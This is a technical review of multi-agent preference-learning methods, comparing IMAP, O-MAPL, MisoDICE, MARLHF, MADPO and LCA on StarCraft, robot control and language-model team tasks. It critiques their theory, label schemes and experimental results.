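| IMAP, shared advantage | 31.7 | 36.2 | 26.2 | 296 | −317 | 3,329 | 31.9 |
| IMAP, local advantages | 33.6 | 38.2 | 27.8 | 361 | −182 | 3,854 | 34.0 |

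In these battles, IMAP with a shared advantage already had most of the full method's lead over SL-MAPPO. Local advantages added about 2 points each time, roughly one standard error of the difference. On the hopper, the shared version did no better than SL-MAPPO, so the whole improvement came from local advantages, which also clearly helped on the reacher. The benefit of local advantages therefore depends on the task, and Bui and colleagues overstate it when they call them crucial in general.

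This comparison is closer to a controlled test of implied rewards than anything in the O-MAPL experiments, because both methods use the same policy algorithm. Some doubt remains because the description of SL-MAPPO doesn't specify whether its reward network keeps learning from new pairs, as IMAP's values do. If the network stopped learning early, its reward would be based on the play of weak teams, the problem Christiano and colleagues saw in Pong.

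### What comparing returns throws away

IMAP already has the return of every episode, so it could fit a reward model to the returns directly. The model would predict a reward at each step and be trained so that these rewards add up to the episode's return. This regression would use the size of each return, whereas comparisons use only the order. If three half-cheetah episodes have returns of 3,850, 3,840 and 100, the first gets the same label against the second as against the third.

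Bui and colleagues argue that regression on episode returns is brittle and that preferences are more robust. Their argument has some merit when returns vary widely. Under a squared-error loss, an error of 1,000 counts 10,000 times as much as an error of 10, so a few unusual episodes can dominate training. The slope of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the gap between two totals is never steeper than 1, even for unusual pairs. Comparisons also let a language model supply labels without assigning a numerical score.

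But none of the experiments shows this gain. According to the appendix, SL-MAPPO fits the same preference labels as IMAP, although the main text describes it as a method that first recovers step-by-step rewards, which could suggest regression on returns. SparseMAPPO doesn't fit a reward model, so its poor results show that a learned reward at every step can help, but not that comparisons are a better way to learn one. Bui and colleagues cite three earlier multi-agent methods that divide an observed return among agents and moments, but they tested none of them. A simple control would have been to keep IMAP's values and policy updates and fit the implied rewards to the returns by squared error.

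The argument about outliers doesn't apply to StarCraft, where every return is +1 or −1. The difference between a win and a loss is always 2, so labelling such a pair loses no information. But the rule in the appendix labels a pair only if one return is strictly higher, so it skips ties. Under these labels, every win must score above every loss, but wins don't have to score the same as each other. A reward model could give 100 to one kind of win, 1 to another and 0 to a loss. A policy that achieves the first kind 5% of the time and otherwise loses would then earn 5 on average, more than a policy that always achieves the second kind. Labelling ties as 0.5 would discourage such unequal scores and has no downside. The main text instead marks the first of two tied episodes as better, which has the same effect on average if the order is random, but adds noise.

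If the algorithm skips ties, labels are also scarce when the team rarely wins, which is when it needs them most. With a win rate of 2%, only about 4% of random pairs contain one win and one loss, and with no wins there are no labels.

### Why labels without noise have no best fit

Bui and colleagues support IMAP with a recovery theorem. The theorem assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the dataset contains every possible pair of trajectories, each compared many times. As the number of comparisons grows, the total implied reward of each trajectory approaches its true return plus a constant shared by all trajectories. A companion result correctly shows that such a constant doesn't change which policies are best, since every policy gains the same amount.

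The theorem depends on noise in the labels, because the size of the gap between two episodes' returns can be inferred only from disagreement among labels. IMAP-Rule always labels the episode with the higher return as preferred, so widening the learned gap always lowers the loss. The loss per label is 0.31 for a learned gap of 1, 0.13 for a gap of 2 and 0.00005 for a gap of 10.

The same is true of the reward function as a whole. If a reward function ranks every labelled pair correctly, each doubling of it doubles all the gaps and lowers the loss on every pair. No finite reward function is the best fit, so the theorem's proof doesn't apply to these labels, because it relies on the best fit being unique up to a constant. In practice the gaps grow more slowly as the slope of the loss becomes tiny, so their final sizes depend on the length of training and the size of its steps, as well as on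 the returns.

IMAP's regulariser, a term that penalises extreme implied rewards, stops the growth but also helps determine the gaps. If IMAP uses the same bonus as O-MAPL, φ(x) = x − x²/2, the best gap for a single pair of one-step episodes is about 0.67, whether the true returns were 3 and 2 or 300 and 2. Adding the Bradley-Terry noise back doesn't restore the guarantee either. If 73% of the labels favour the better episode, the regularised gap is about 0.31 instead of the correct 1. The theorem doesn't cover the algorithm's combination of noise-free labels and a regulariser, because it assumes noisy labels and no regulariser.

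This matters less when outcomes are predictable, because the best trajectory is still the best if the labels preserve the order. When outcomes depend on chance, choosing a policy means weighing good outcomes against bad ones, and relying on the order alone can lead to the wrong choice, as in Knox and colleagues' example of the risky action. The theorem also requires every possible pair, which is infeasible because ten agents with ten actions each have 10²⁰ possible action sequences in just two steps.

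The regulariser could also explain part of IMAP's lead. SL-MAPPO trains on the same noise-free labels, but its loss, as printed, has no term limiting the size of the rewards. Adding such a term to SL-MAPPO would be an easy way to test this.

### What the language model adds to IMAP

Replacing the result-based labels with labels from Qwen-4B raised the average win rate from 32.5% to 35.9%. The increase was largest in the five-against-five Terran battle (from 46.8% to 55.5%), and there was no increase in the ten-against-ten one. Bui and colleagues chose a small model that runs locally because online training constantly needs new labels.

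They attribute the gain to the model's grasp of strategy, such as efficient targeting. But the sample prompt is the same outcome summary as in the O-MAPL experiments, which contains nothing about targeting. The prompt does include information that IMAP-Rule never receives. Under the ±1 reward, two defeats tie even if one team left a single enemy alive and the other left all five. The prompt includes these counts, so the language model can rank the two defeats, which is especially helpful early on, when nearly all battles are lost. A short program could rank them too, and would again be a useful baseline.

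The choice of language model affected win rates more than the switch from rules to a language model. In the three five-against-five battles, the average win rate was 49.2% with Qwen-4B and 47.8% with Gemma3-4B. With Gemma3-270M, which is about fifteen times smaller, it was 30.5%, below the 44.3% that IMAP-Rule achieved without a language model. In the Terran battle, the smallest model led to a win rate of 32.7%, compared with 38.1% for SL-MAPPO, although Bui and colleagues describe even this model's signal as better than the baselines.

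### How MisoDICE sorts recordings before imitating them

MisoDICE works offline and has no returns to compare, at least in its main version. For each task, Bui and colleagues mixed 200 recordings of expert teams with 1,000 recordings of poor ones and removed the quality labels. Imitating the whole mixture would mostly teach poor play. MisoDICE first tries to find the expert recordings:

1. It draws 2,000 random pairs, and GPT-4o labels the better recording in each.
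2. It trains O-MAPL on these labels and computes the implied reward of every recorded step.
3. It adds up the rewards in each recording, ranks all 1,200 and treats the top 200 as the expert set.

The mixture contains 719,400 possible pairs. GPT-4o is given 2,000 of them, so each recording appears in about three. Fitting a reward spreads the information from these 2,000 pairs to all recordings and can average out some of GPT-4o's mistakes, but it can't correct mistakes that GPT-4o makes consistently.

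The second stage is imitation. It trains a policy to match the states and actions in the expert set, with a smaller penalty for straying from the full mixture. The full mixture is useful because 200 recordings may not cover every situation. A classifier learns to tell steps in the expert set from steps in the mixture, which gives an estimate of how many times more common each step is in the expert set than in the mixture. For example, a step that makes up 3% of the expert set and 1% of the mixture has a ratio of 3.

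The logarithm of this ratio serves as a reward, from which MisoDICE learns a team value function ν with linear mixing. It then trains every agent by weighted cloning, where the weight of a recorded step is

exp(A/(1 + α) − 1), with A = log(ratio) + γν(s′) − ν(s).

The constant α controls the pull towards the full mixture and is 0.05 in the main experiments. If the value terms cancel, a step with a ratio of 3 gets about eight times the weight of a step with a ratio of 1/3. If they don't cancel, an ordinary-looking action can still get a high weight if it leads to situations that experts reach.

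### MisoDICE's results and its choice of 200

The table averages the results of the GPT-4o version over 19 StarCraft battles.

| Method | Return | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning all recordings | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| Cloning the selected 200 | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| Cloning both, equally weighted | 8.0 | 4.9 |
| O-MAPL trained on GPT-4o's labels | 7.1 | 3.9 |
| Reward model, then MARL (MARL-SL) | 8.6 | 5.6 |
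| Single-agent version for each agent | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| MisoDICE with a plain sum of values | 8.9 | 4.2 |
| MisoDICE | 9.7 | 7.4 |

MisoDICE had the best average on both measures, but it was still very weak, winning only 7% of its battles. O-MAPL did no better than cloning all the recordings, and the two-phase baseline had a higher return than O-MAPL in 18 of the 19 battles. This may be partly because only one recording in six came from an expert, so 69% of random pairs contained two poor recordings and only 28% compared an expert with a poor team. O-MAPL's own tier labels always compared teams of different quality.

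MisoDICE also benefits from having an expert set of 200 recordings, exactly the number of real expert recordings in the mixture. Someone with a truly unlabelled dataset would have to guess that number. When Bui and colleagues selected 400 recordings instead, the average win rate fell from 7.4% to 3.8%, and with 50 it fell to 3.0%. They describe performance as relatively robust to this choice, which fits the returns better than the win rates.

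### GPT-4o's labels against a rule

Bui and colleagues also tested a rule that labels the recording with the higher return as better. The average win rate was 6.4% with the rule and 7.4% with GPT-4o. The win rate was higher with GPT-4o in 16 battles, lower in one and the same in two. With the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, the average was 4.6%, so a weak language model again did worse than a simple rule.

The 1-point gain from GPT-4o is less certain than it looks from the number of battles. Cloning all the recordings doesn't use the labeller's preferences, but its average win rate was also higher in the GPT-4o experiment, at 4.1% against 3.6%. The labels can't have caused this difference, which is about half as large as GPT-4o's gain.

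The rule is also an odd choice, because if the return of every recording is known, the top 200 can be picked directly by return, without preference labels or O-MAPL. This would be the natural baseline for the whole sorting stage. In the robot tasks, all the labels come from a rule, as in the O-MAPL experiments. On these tasks, MisoDICE scored 207 on the hopper and 2,026 on the ant, while cloning the selected recordings scored 158 and 1,911. On the half-cheetah they scored about the same, at −72 and −73.

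Bui and colleagues gave MisoDICE the true expert recordings to see how much perfect sorting would help. Its average return over the SMAC, Protoss and Terran battles was only about 0.4 higher than with GPT-4o's labels. This small gap is not good evidence that GPT-4o found most of the experts, because something other than the labels must have changed between the two experiments. The return from cloning all the recordings also rose, by 2.0, although better sorting should make little or no difference to it. Counting how many of the 200 selected recordings came from expert teams would measure the sorting directly.

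## Two-phase and direct preference learning for teams of language models

O-MAPL, a direct method, beat a two-phase baseline in every StarCraft battle. Liu and colleagues developed both a two-phase and a direct method for language models that work together, in a framework they call MAPL (Multi-Agent Preference Learning), but their two-phase method did better on most tasks.

Each agent in MAPL receives a prompt and writes a text response instead of controlling a unit. The system merges the responses into one solution, such as a program with one function from each agent. Each action is a whole response, and there are far too many possible responses to estimate a value for each, so methods like QMIX are impractical.

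### One iteration of training

MAPL alternates between collecting labels and updating the agents. One iteration has five steps:

1. The agents attempt a set of tasks together, and the algorithm records each joint trajectory.
2. A comparator, which is a second policy, attempts the same tasks. In the first iteration the agents simply try again.
3. An annotator marks the trajectory with the higher return as better and discards ties, until there are 20 labelled pairs.
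4. The algorithm keeps the four pairs whose winners have the highest returns.
5. It updates the agents on these pairs and, with less weight, on pairs from earlier iterations.

In the main experiments, the comparator is a copy of the current agents, so a label compares two attempts by the same team. The comparator could also be an earlier version of the team or a larger model.

In step 4, the algorithm must know how large each winner's return is, which a person who only compares pairs would not provide. Liu and colleagues suggest using a learned reward or a hand-written metric when the true return is unavailable, but their main results rely on the true return.

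### MARLHF: a reward model and group-relative updates

The two-phase version is MARLHF, short for MARL from human feedback. Its reward model r̂ scores a joint response aₜ given the joint history hₜ, which contains everything that the agents have read and written so far. For a preferred trajectory w and a rejected trajectory l, the loss is

loss = −log σ(Σₜ r̂(hₜʷ, aₜʷ) − Σₜ r̂(hₜˡ, aₜˡ)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This is the usual Bradley-Terry loss with histories in place of states.

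The algorithm then freezes the reward model and trains the agents with MAGRPO, a multi-agent version of group relative policy optimisation. The team makes G attempts at the same task, with G = 4 in the experiments, and the reward model predicts the return of each. The advantage A of an attempt is its predicted return minus the group's average. The loss is

loss = −(1/G) Σ_g [G/(G − 1) · A_g − η log(π(h_g)/π_ref(h_g))] log π(h_g).

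Here π(h_g) is the probability that the current team writes all the responses in attempt g, and π_ref is a fixed reference team. The constant η, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the algorithm penalises departures from the reference. The update treats the bracket as a fixed number. If the predicted returns are 3, 2, 2 and 1, the first attempt has an advantage of 1. Multiplying this by 4/3 gives 1.33, the first attempt's lead over the average of the other three.

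This update needs no critic, but it does not divide credit among the agents. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) explains that every agent's update uses the same advantage, as in standard MAPPO.

The formula in *Dr. MAS* (2026) also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's returns, and Liu and colleagues turn on normalisation for three of their four tasks. Normalising is useful with error-free labels because they leave the scale of the learned reward undetermined. But predictions of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99 produce the same normalised advantages as 3, 2, 2 and 1, so tiny errors in the reward model can have a large effect when all four attempts are about equally good.

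### Direct preference optimisation and MADPO

The direct version, MADPO, extends a method for single language models by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same goal as two-phase training of language models. This is a KL-regularised objective like O-MAPL's, with a reference model in place of the recorded behaviour. For a prompt x and a response y, the best policy is

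π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where β sets the size of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. But it is the same for two responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so Z(x) cancels. The loss then contains nothing but probabilities that the language model can calculate:

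loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x))).

The policy is thus its own reward model, with an implicit reward of β log(π/π_ref). With β = 0.1, a reward difference of 1 requires the ratio of the two responses' probabilities to change by a factor of about 22,000. If each response has 200 tokens (words or parts of words), small changes to each token are enough to produce this factor: every token of the preferred response becomes 2.5% more likely and every token of the rejected one 2.5% less likely.

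MADPO applies this loss to whole team histories:

loss = −log σ(η log(π(hʷ)/π_ref(hʷ)) − η log(π(hˡ)/π_ref(hˡ))).

When agents respond independently, the log-probability of the team's responses is the sum of the log-probabilities of each agent's responses across turns. Each agent therefore adjusts only its own responses, but the size of the adjustment depends on how well the whole team's implicit reward already fits the preference label. MADPO has no agent weights, unlike AMADPO, which weighted agents by their estimated contributions.

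The derivation assumes that the team can produce any probability distribution over complete histories, which independent agents can't do. In the left-or-right matching game, suppose all four combinations are equally common in the labelled pairs. A label favouring left-left over left-right pushes the second agent towards left, while a label favouring right-right over right-left pushes it towards right. These effects cancel for both agents, so MADPO leaves them choosing at random and they match half the time.

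MARLHF can do better in this game. Its reward model takes both choices as input, so it can learn to reward matching. If the agents go left slightly more often than right, going left becomes the better choice for each of them, and further updates reinforce it until they nearly always match.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare two-phase training with DPO for single models. They prove that if the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy cannot represent the ideal policy, two-phase training with unlimited data finds the best policy available, while DPO may not. They also give a case in which DPO still does worse even when it collects fresh comparisons. If instead the policy can represent the ideal policy but the reward model cannot represent the true reward, DPO has the advantage.

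### Three arrangements of agents and comparator

Liu and colleagues distinguish decentralised teams, in which each agent sees only its own history, from centralised ones, in which a policy sees the joint history. They test three arrangements:

- Dec-Dec has decentralised agents and a decentralised comparator.
- Cen-Cen has a centralised policy and a centralised comparator.
- Dec-Cen has decentralised agents and a centralised comparator.

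Dec-Cen's comparator has more information than the agents, so it should find better solutions for them to learn from, but those solutions may depend on information the agents don't have. Suppose a request requires four function calls. A coordinator can assign the first two to one agent and the last two to the other, and vary the assignment from task to task. Two agents that can't communicate may both make the first two calls. The label correctly marks the coordinator's solution as better, but the agents can't tell from it which two calls each should make.

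The same difficulty affects both methods. MADPO raises the probability of each agent's part separately, without the information that made the parts fit together. In MARLHF, the reward model may learn features of centralised solutions that the agents rarely produce, and then be unreliable on their actual solutions.

### Writing, coding, tool use and travel planning

The experiments use small models from the Qwen family, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

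| Task | Two decentralised agents | One centralised model | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | 250 | 250 |
| Writing Python functions | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 66 | 16 |
| Calling software tools | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | 160 | 40 |
| Planning short trips | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | 60 | 22 |

In the writing task, one agent writes a short summary and the other a more detailed one. In the coding task, one writes a helper function and the other the main function. In the tool-use task, the agents split the function calls between them, and in the travel task, they divide a trip into logistics and activities.

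The results below are averages over five runs. The writing score is a weighted measure of quality, and the other columns give the percentages of tests passed, correct tool use, and travel plans that satisfy commonsense constraints.

| Method | Writing | Coding | Tool use | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One untrained model | 30.3 | 56.3 | 47.5 | 71.3 |
| Untrained team, no communication | 22.9 | 50.0 | 12.8 | 66.2 |
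| MAGRPO with the true reward | 93.5 | 71.3 | 43.8 | 76.2 |
| MARLHF, Dec-Dec | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 |
| MADPO, Dec-Dec | 92.9 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 41.5 |
| MARLHF, Cen-Cen | 92.0 | 64.4 | 38.5 | 76.4 |
| MADPO, Cen-Cen | 87.4 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 73.6 |
| MARLHF, Dec-Cen | 56.4 | 20.3 | 14.9 | 62.4 |
| MADPO, Dec-Cen | 74.9 | 16.5 | 11.1 | 40.6 |

MARLHF did better than MADPO in 8 of the 12 comparisons. It led in six of the eight with decentralised agents, while each method led in two of the four with a centralised policy. This pattern fits the theory, since a centralised policy can coordinate its choices and so comes closer to satisfying DPO's assumption, but four comparisons with a centralised policy are very few.

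Some of these differences are also tiny. The published tables give no spreads, and the coding test has only 16 problems, so each problem is worth about 6 points. MARLHF's 2.2-point lead in Dec-Dec coding is fewer than two of the 80 attempts across five runs. The largest difference is in travel planning, where decentralised MADPO did much worse than the untrained team and none of its plans met the stricter standard, which includes the budget and the user's preferences. 13.1% of MARLHF's plans met it.

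Liu and colleagues conclude that MAPL approaches the performance of training on the true reward. This holds for writing, but for travel planning they compare MARLHF's centralised 8-billion-parameter model with a decentralised team of smaller models. In tool use, decentralised MARLHF was correct about half as often as the decentralised team trained on the true reward, and less than half as often as a single untrained model. But the single model made 2.4 calls and each MARLHF agent made 1.0, so the team may still be useful when speed matters.

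Dec-Cen was the worst arrangement in nearly every case, and in coding it left both teams scoring far below the untrained team. But a centralised comparator is also a larger model, and size alone can lower scores. When Liu and colleagues gave MARLHF a decentralised comparator of twice the usual size, its writing score fell by 19 points, compared with 30 in Dec-Cen. In coding the falls were 12 and 41 points. In travel planning the decentralised comparator produced the larger fall. Missing shared information is therefore a convincing explanation for the coding result, but elsewhere its effect is hard to separate from that of size.

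### What changes the ranking

Liu and colleagues varied the data, the comparator and the policy algorithm in the Dec-Dec arrangement. Each cell below gives MARLHF's result first and MADPO's second. Only MARLHF changes in the last row, so that row repeats MADPO's main results.

| Condition | Writing | Coding | Tool use | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main setup | 86.3 / 92.9 | 61.0 / 58.8 | 22.7 / 15.6 | 70.5 / 41.5 |
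| Labels collected once, before training | 70.9 / 87.1 | 46.4 / 23.0 | 7.5 / 3.1 | 63.6 / 46.8 |
| Comparator twice as large | 66.9 / 61.3 | 48.8 / 49.2 | 18.8 / 3.8 | 56.4 / 43.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro as comparator | 70.1 / 74.6 | 63.5 / 65.7 | 21.8 / 22.7 | 71.2 / 47.4 |
| MARLHF with a centralised critic | 23.9 / 92.9 | 46.5 / 58.8 | 7.2 / 15.6 | 37.5 / 41.5 |

With labels collected once, the algorithm kept the best 16 of 80 pairs from the untrained team. With fresh labels, it spread the same total over four iterations. At least in coding, the early pairs had poor coverage because the untrained models hardly ever cooperated. As a result, one agent learned to do all the work while the other stayed idle, and adding more pairs of the same kind didn't help.

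MARLHF also benefited more than MADPO from keeping old pairs. Its best results came from multiplying their weight by more than 0.5 at each iteration. The main setup uses a factor of 0.8 for MARLHF and 0.2 for MADPO, so after three iterations a pair keeps about half its weight in MARLHF and less than 1% in MADPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reward model needs varied examples, including bad ones, while a direct method mostly needs good examples to imitate.

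A stronger comparator is not necessarily better, because the agents may be unable to reproduce its solutions even when both have the same information. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger model from another family, as the comparator, MADPO overtook MARLHF in coding and tool use. It was already ahead in writing, so it led on three of the four tasks, though by no more than 5 points. The general finding that two-phase learning wins therefore depends on which model supplies the second solution in each pair.

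The policy algorithm had the largest effect. Replacing MAGRPO with an actor-critic algorithm, which trains a critic as MAPPO does, made MARLHF perform worse than MADPO on all four tasks. The actor-critic algorithm failed only when its critic had to learn from an imperfect reward model. With the true reward, it scored 95.2 in writing, 75.2 in coding, 53.4 in tool use and 84.3 in travel planning.

### Why the StarCraft ranking was different

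The experiments of Bui and colleagues and those of Liu and colleagues have several differences that could have reversed the ranking:

| | O-MAPL in StarCraft | MAPL |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled pairs | 2,000, fixed | 80 collected and 16 kept, fresh |
| New behaviour during policy training | None | New attempts at every update |
| Two-phase policy algorithm | OMIGA, which learns values offline | MAGRPO, which has no critic |
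| Direct method | Team values, then weighted cloning | DPO on whole histories |

Two-phase learning may depend more on trying out new behaviour than on getting new labels for it. Fixed labels alone do not explain the reversal, since MARLHF still beat MADPO on three of four tasks when all the labels were collected at the start. In that test, MARLHF's agents still wrote new solutions in phase two and the reward model scored them, whereas SL-MARL, the two-phase baseline in StarCraft, had to train on old recordings. The IMAP experiments, in which the two-phase baseline usually beat an online version of O-MAPL, are consistent with this.

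The policy algorithm is another strong candidate. SL-MARL and the actor-critic version of MARLHF, which did very badly, both learned a value function from an imperfect reward. However, the two-phase baseline in the IMAP experiments also used a critic and did well. A critic trained on fresh battles with thousands of decisions may be less sensitive to errors in the reward than one trained on a few language tasks, but nobody has compared the two under the same conditions.

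Which direct method is used seems to matter less. O-MAPL learns a value function and can weight agents differently, while MADPO does neither. But CPL, a direct method which also does neither, did better on average than any of the learned rewards in Kou and colleagues' offline StarCraft experiments, so direct methods can do well offline without O-MAPL's value function. Running MADPO on O-MAPL's recordings would test this properly.

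Language also poses a problem that doesn't arise with StarCraft's short list of actions, because two plans can mean the same thing but share few words. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit reward models and DPO-style implicit ones from the same language models, with the same data and loss. The implicit models relied more on particular tokens and were usually worse at ranking paraphrased or translated responses, although they did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. If the same happens in MADPO, learning that one travel plan is good may do little to raise the reward for an equivalent plan in different words.

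MADPO may have failed in travel planning because a model that can rank solutions correctly cannot necessarily write them. Razin and colleagues trained an implicit reward model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. It ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly but never generated a correct cycle. The DPO loss can even fall when both responses become less likely, if the likelihood of the rejected one falls faster. MARLHF's policy training uses solutions that the agents write, so it can correct this problem more directly.

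The number of labels is harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues show that DPO can need many more comparisons than a reward model when only a few features determine the reward. They also found that explicit reward learning did better as they reduced the labels from 9,000 to 1,000. By that reasoning, MAPL's 16 pairs should favour the two-phase method. But when Liu and colleagues added labels in writing and tool use, MARLHF improved more than MADPO, which suggests that the reward model was short of data.

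Two other differences remain untested. The tool-use and travel prompts ask for a complete solution in one response, so reward errors cannot build up over hundreds of steps as they can in a StarCraft battle. The language teams also have only two or three agents, far fewer than StarCraft's teams of 20. Adding a third agent in the tool-use task lowered MARLHF's score from 22.7 to 18.4, barely above the untrained team's 17.5, and MADPO's fell to 15.1. In travel planning, both methods improved by 2 to 3 points with a third agent.

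Computing time also matters when the scores are close. In Dec-Dec writing, MARLHF took 15 hours on one GPU and MADPO took 7. Liu and colleagues do not compare the methods with equal computing time.

### Labels that are always right

All the labels in the main experiments follow a known reward function, and the annotator never picks the trajectory with the lower return. Discarding ties makes the labels even cleaner, because people would probably disagree most about close or tied pairs. The main setup therefore does not test how either method handles labeller error.

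The reward functions are also simpler than the judgements they replace. For writing, the reward depends on the two summaries' lengths, vocabulary and use of transition words, and does not compare them with the Reddit post. Two fluent summaries of the wrong post could therefore get the maximum reward, and a human labeller who noticed the mistake would disagree with the label. The vocabulary-based score may also have helped MADPO in its best decentralised task, because it suits an implicit reward that relies on particular words.

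## Language models that rank each agent's contribution

The labels behind O-MAPL and MAPL compare whole teams. In *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) instead ask a language model about one agent at a time. Their two-phase method, LCA (LLM-guided credit assignment), is meant for tasks with sparse rewards. The language model ranks pairs of consecutive states from each agent's viewpoint, and a scoring function learns from the rankings. Each agent's reward for a step is the increase in its own score.

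LCA builds on a single-agent method that the same group published a few months earlier in *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2024). The single-agent experiments are more informative about labelling errors because they include controls that the multi-agent experiments lack.

### One question per agent

Suppose two agents have to press two switches. In one step, the first agent moves towards its switch and the second moves away from its own. A labeller then has to say whether the team's new state is better. If the labeller says yes, training rewards the second agent for moving away, and if the labeller says no, training punishes the first agent for moving closer.

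LCA encodes each state once per agent, marking that agent as the "ego" agent and the others as its teammates. The prompt describes the task and the team's goal. The language model evaluates the change in state from the ego agent's viewpoint, assuming the teammates act well. In the example, it can rate the first agent's step as good and the second's as bad.

DPM also had a language model judge individual agents, but by comparing teammates with one another. LCA compares an agent's situation with its own situation one step earlier, so the labeller never has to decide whether one agent's drawing fire is worth more than a teammate's shooting.

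In the single-agent study, such a prompt has four parts: a description of the environment and the task, a worked example, the two states, and a closing question. When the task is balancing a pole on a cart, the prompt describes a pole that leaned 0.6 radians to the right and now leans 0.1, and the question is whether this was a good transition. Someone must write a program that turns states into sentences and decide which features those sentences mention. These choices put some human knowledge of the task into the prompt.

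The closing question always has the same form, so a model that tends to answer yes would approve too many steps. The scoring function can correct this if the data also contain the reverse step. If the model approves both the step from s to s′ and the step back, each state gets one vote and the votes cancel.

The assumption about teammates is useful because agents act almost at random early in training. A labeller who accounted for this might call every move towards a switch pointless, since the teammate will probably never reach the other one. But the assumption hides coordination problems. In the left-or-right matching game, a teammate who acts well matches whatever the agent chooses, so left and right look equally good from both viewpoints, and the rankings give neither agent a reason to pick one.

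Longer tasks give the language model more information for its labels, because the encoding includes the teammates. If one agent is already beside the left switch, the model can prefer that the other go right. If both start midway between the switches, it may favour both walking towards the same one.

### From rankings to rewards

Let Φᵢ(s) be the score of state s for agent i. The scoring function learns from the rankings through the usual Bradley-Terry formula, with these scores in place of total rewards. The reward for moving from s to s′ is

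rᵢ = Φᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s).

If a step raises the first agent's score from 2.0 to 2.6 and lowers the second's from 1.5 to 1.1, their rewards are 0.6 and −0.4.

A plain two-phase method would use the score Φᵢ(s′) itself as the reward, including an arbitrary constant that the preference labels do not determine. Taking differences between scores removes this constant, since adding 5 to every score leaves the differences unchanged.

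### What repeated questions do

A language model may give different answers when asked the same question several times. Suppose a fraction p of its answers prefers the new state, and write d for the score difference Φᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s). The average loss on this pair is

−[p log(1/(1 + exp(−d))) + (1 − p) log(1/(1 + exp(d)))].

Its slope with respect to d is 1/(1 + exp(−d)) − p. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which means that the predicted probability equals p. Solving for d gives

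d = log(p/(1 − p)).

The fitted difference is about 2.2 if 90% of the answers agree, 1.1 at 75%, 0.4 at 60% and zero at 50%. Because LCA uses this difference as the reward, steps on which the language model's answers conflict get little or no reward. If the reward were the plain score, two states that each scored 4 would both still get a reward of 4.

Repeating the question also lowers the chance of a reward that points the wrong way. The table shows the effect of using four answers, assuming each is right 75% of the time and the errors are independent.

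| Correct answers | Fitted difference in favour of the better state | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | Positive, without limit | 32% |
| 3 of 4 | 1.1 | 42% |
| 2 of 4 | 0 | 21% |
| 1 of 4 | −1.1 | 5% |
| 0 of 4 | Negative, without limit | 0.4% |

A single answer would be wrong 25% of the time. With four answers, the error rate falls to about 5%, and the agent gets no reward in another 21% of cases.

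However, independence is a strong assumption. If the language model misreads a map the same way every time, all four answers are wrong, and the scoring function learns the error as strongly as it would learn a correct answer, because the data doesn't distinguish the two cases. Repeated questions measure the model's consistency, which is a good guide to accuracy only when errors vary between answers.

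*Navigating Noisy Feedback* proves that the scores of two states converge to the same value as the answers about them approach an even split. The proof treats each pair separately, but a state normally appears in several pairs. Suppose four cells, A, B, C and D, are arranged in that order around a square, so D is next to A. Suppose also that 75% of answers in each case prefer B to A, C to B and D to C, while the answers about A and D are evenly split. The best fit scores B, C and D each 0.26 higher than the cell before. D therefore scores 0.78 higher than A, so the step from A to D gets the largest reward even though the language model's answers about that pair were evenly split.

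This isn't necessarily bad, since consistent answers about neighbouring states can fill a gap. But it means uncertainty about a pair doesn't guarantee a reward near zero.

The same proof shows that repeating a question has exactly the same effect on the loss as adding more labels for that pair. New pairs would also average out errors if the scoring function generalises across similar states, and they would cover more of the environment. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether four answers about one pair are more useful than one answer about each of four pairs.

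### How accurate the rankings were

The single-agent study measured accuracy directly, unlike the StarCraft experiments with GPT-4o's labels. Lin and colleagues took 1,000 pairs from each of three grid worlds where an agent must reach a goal behind zero, one or two locked doors. They compared four language models' rankings with the correct ones, then did the same for scoring functions trained on those rankings. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy of the rankings, followed by that of the scoring function.

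| Language model | No locked door | One locked door | Two locked doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 69 / 77 | 54 / 55 | 58 / 66 |
| Mixtral | 76 / 89 | 65 / 74 | 60 / 66 |
| Llama-3 70B | 93 / 98 | 89 / 97 | 90 / 96 |
| GPT-4 | 100 / 100 | 98 / 98 | 99 / 99 |

The scoring function was usually more accurate than the labels it learned from, even with one answer per pair. It must give every state a single score, so it can't fit all the contradictory labels and partly averages them out. GPT-4's labels were already almost perfect, so the scoring functions trained on them were no more accurate. The gain was only one point for the smallest model with one locked door, where its labels were close to random guesses.

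Policies trained on score differences usually did better in the grid worlds than policies trained on the plain score. With rankings from GPT-4 or Llama-3 70B, they learned fastest and reached the highest return. With single answers from Mixtral or Llama-3 8B, neither kind of reward produced a successful policy when there were locked doors.

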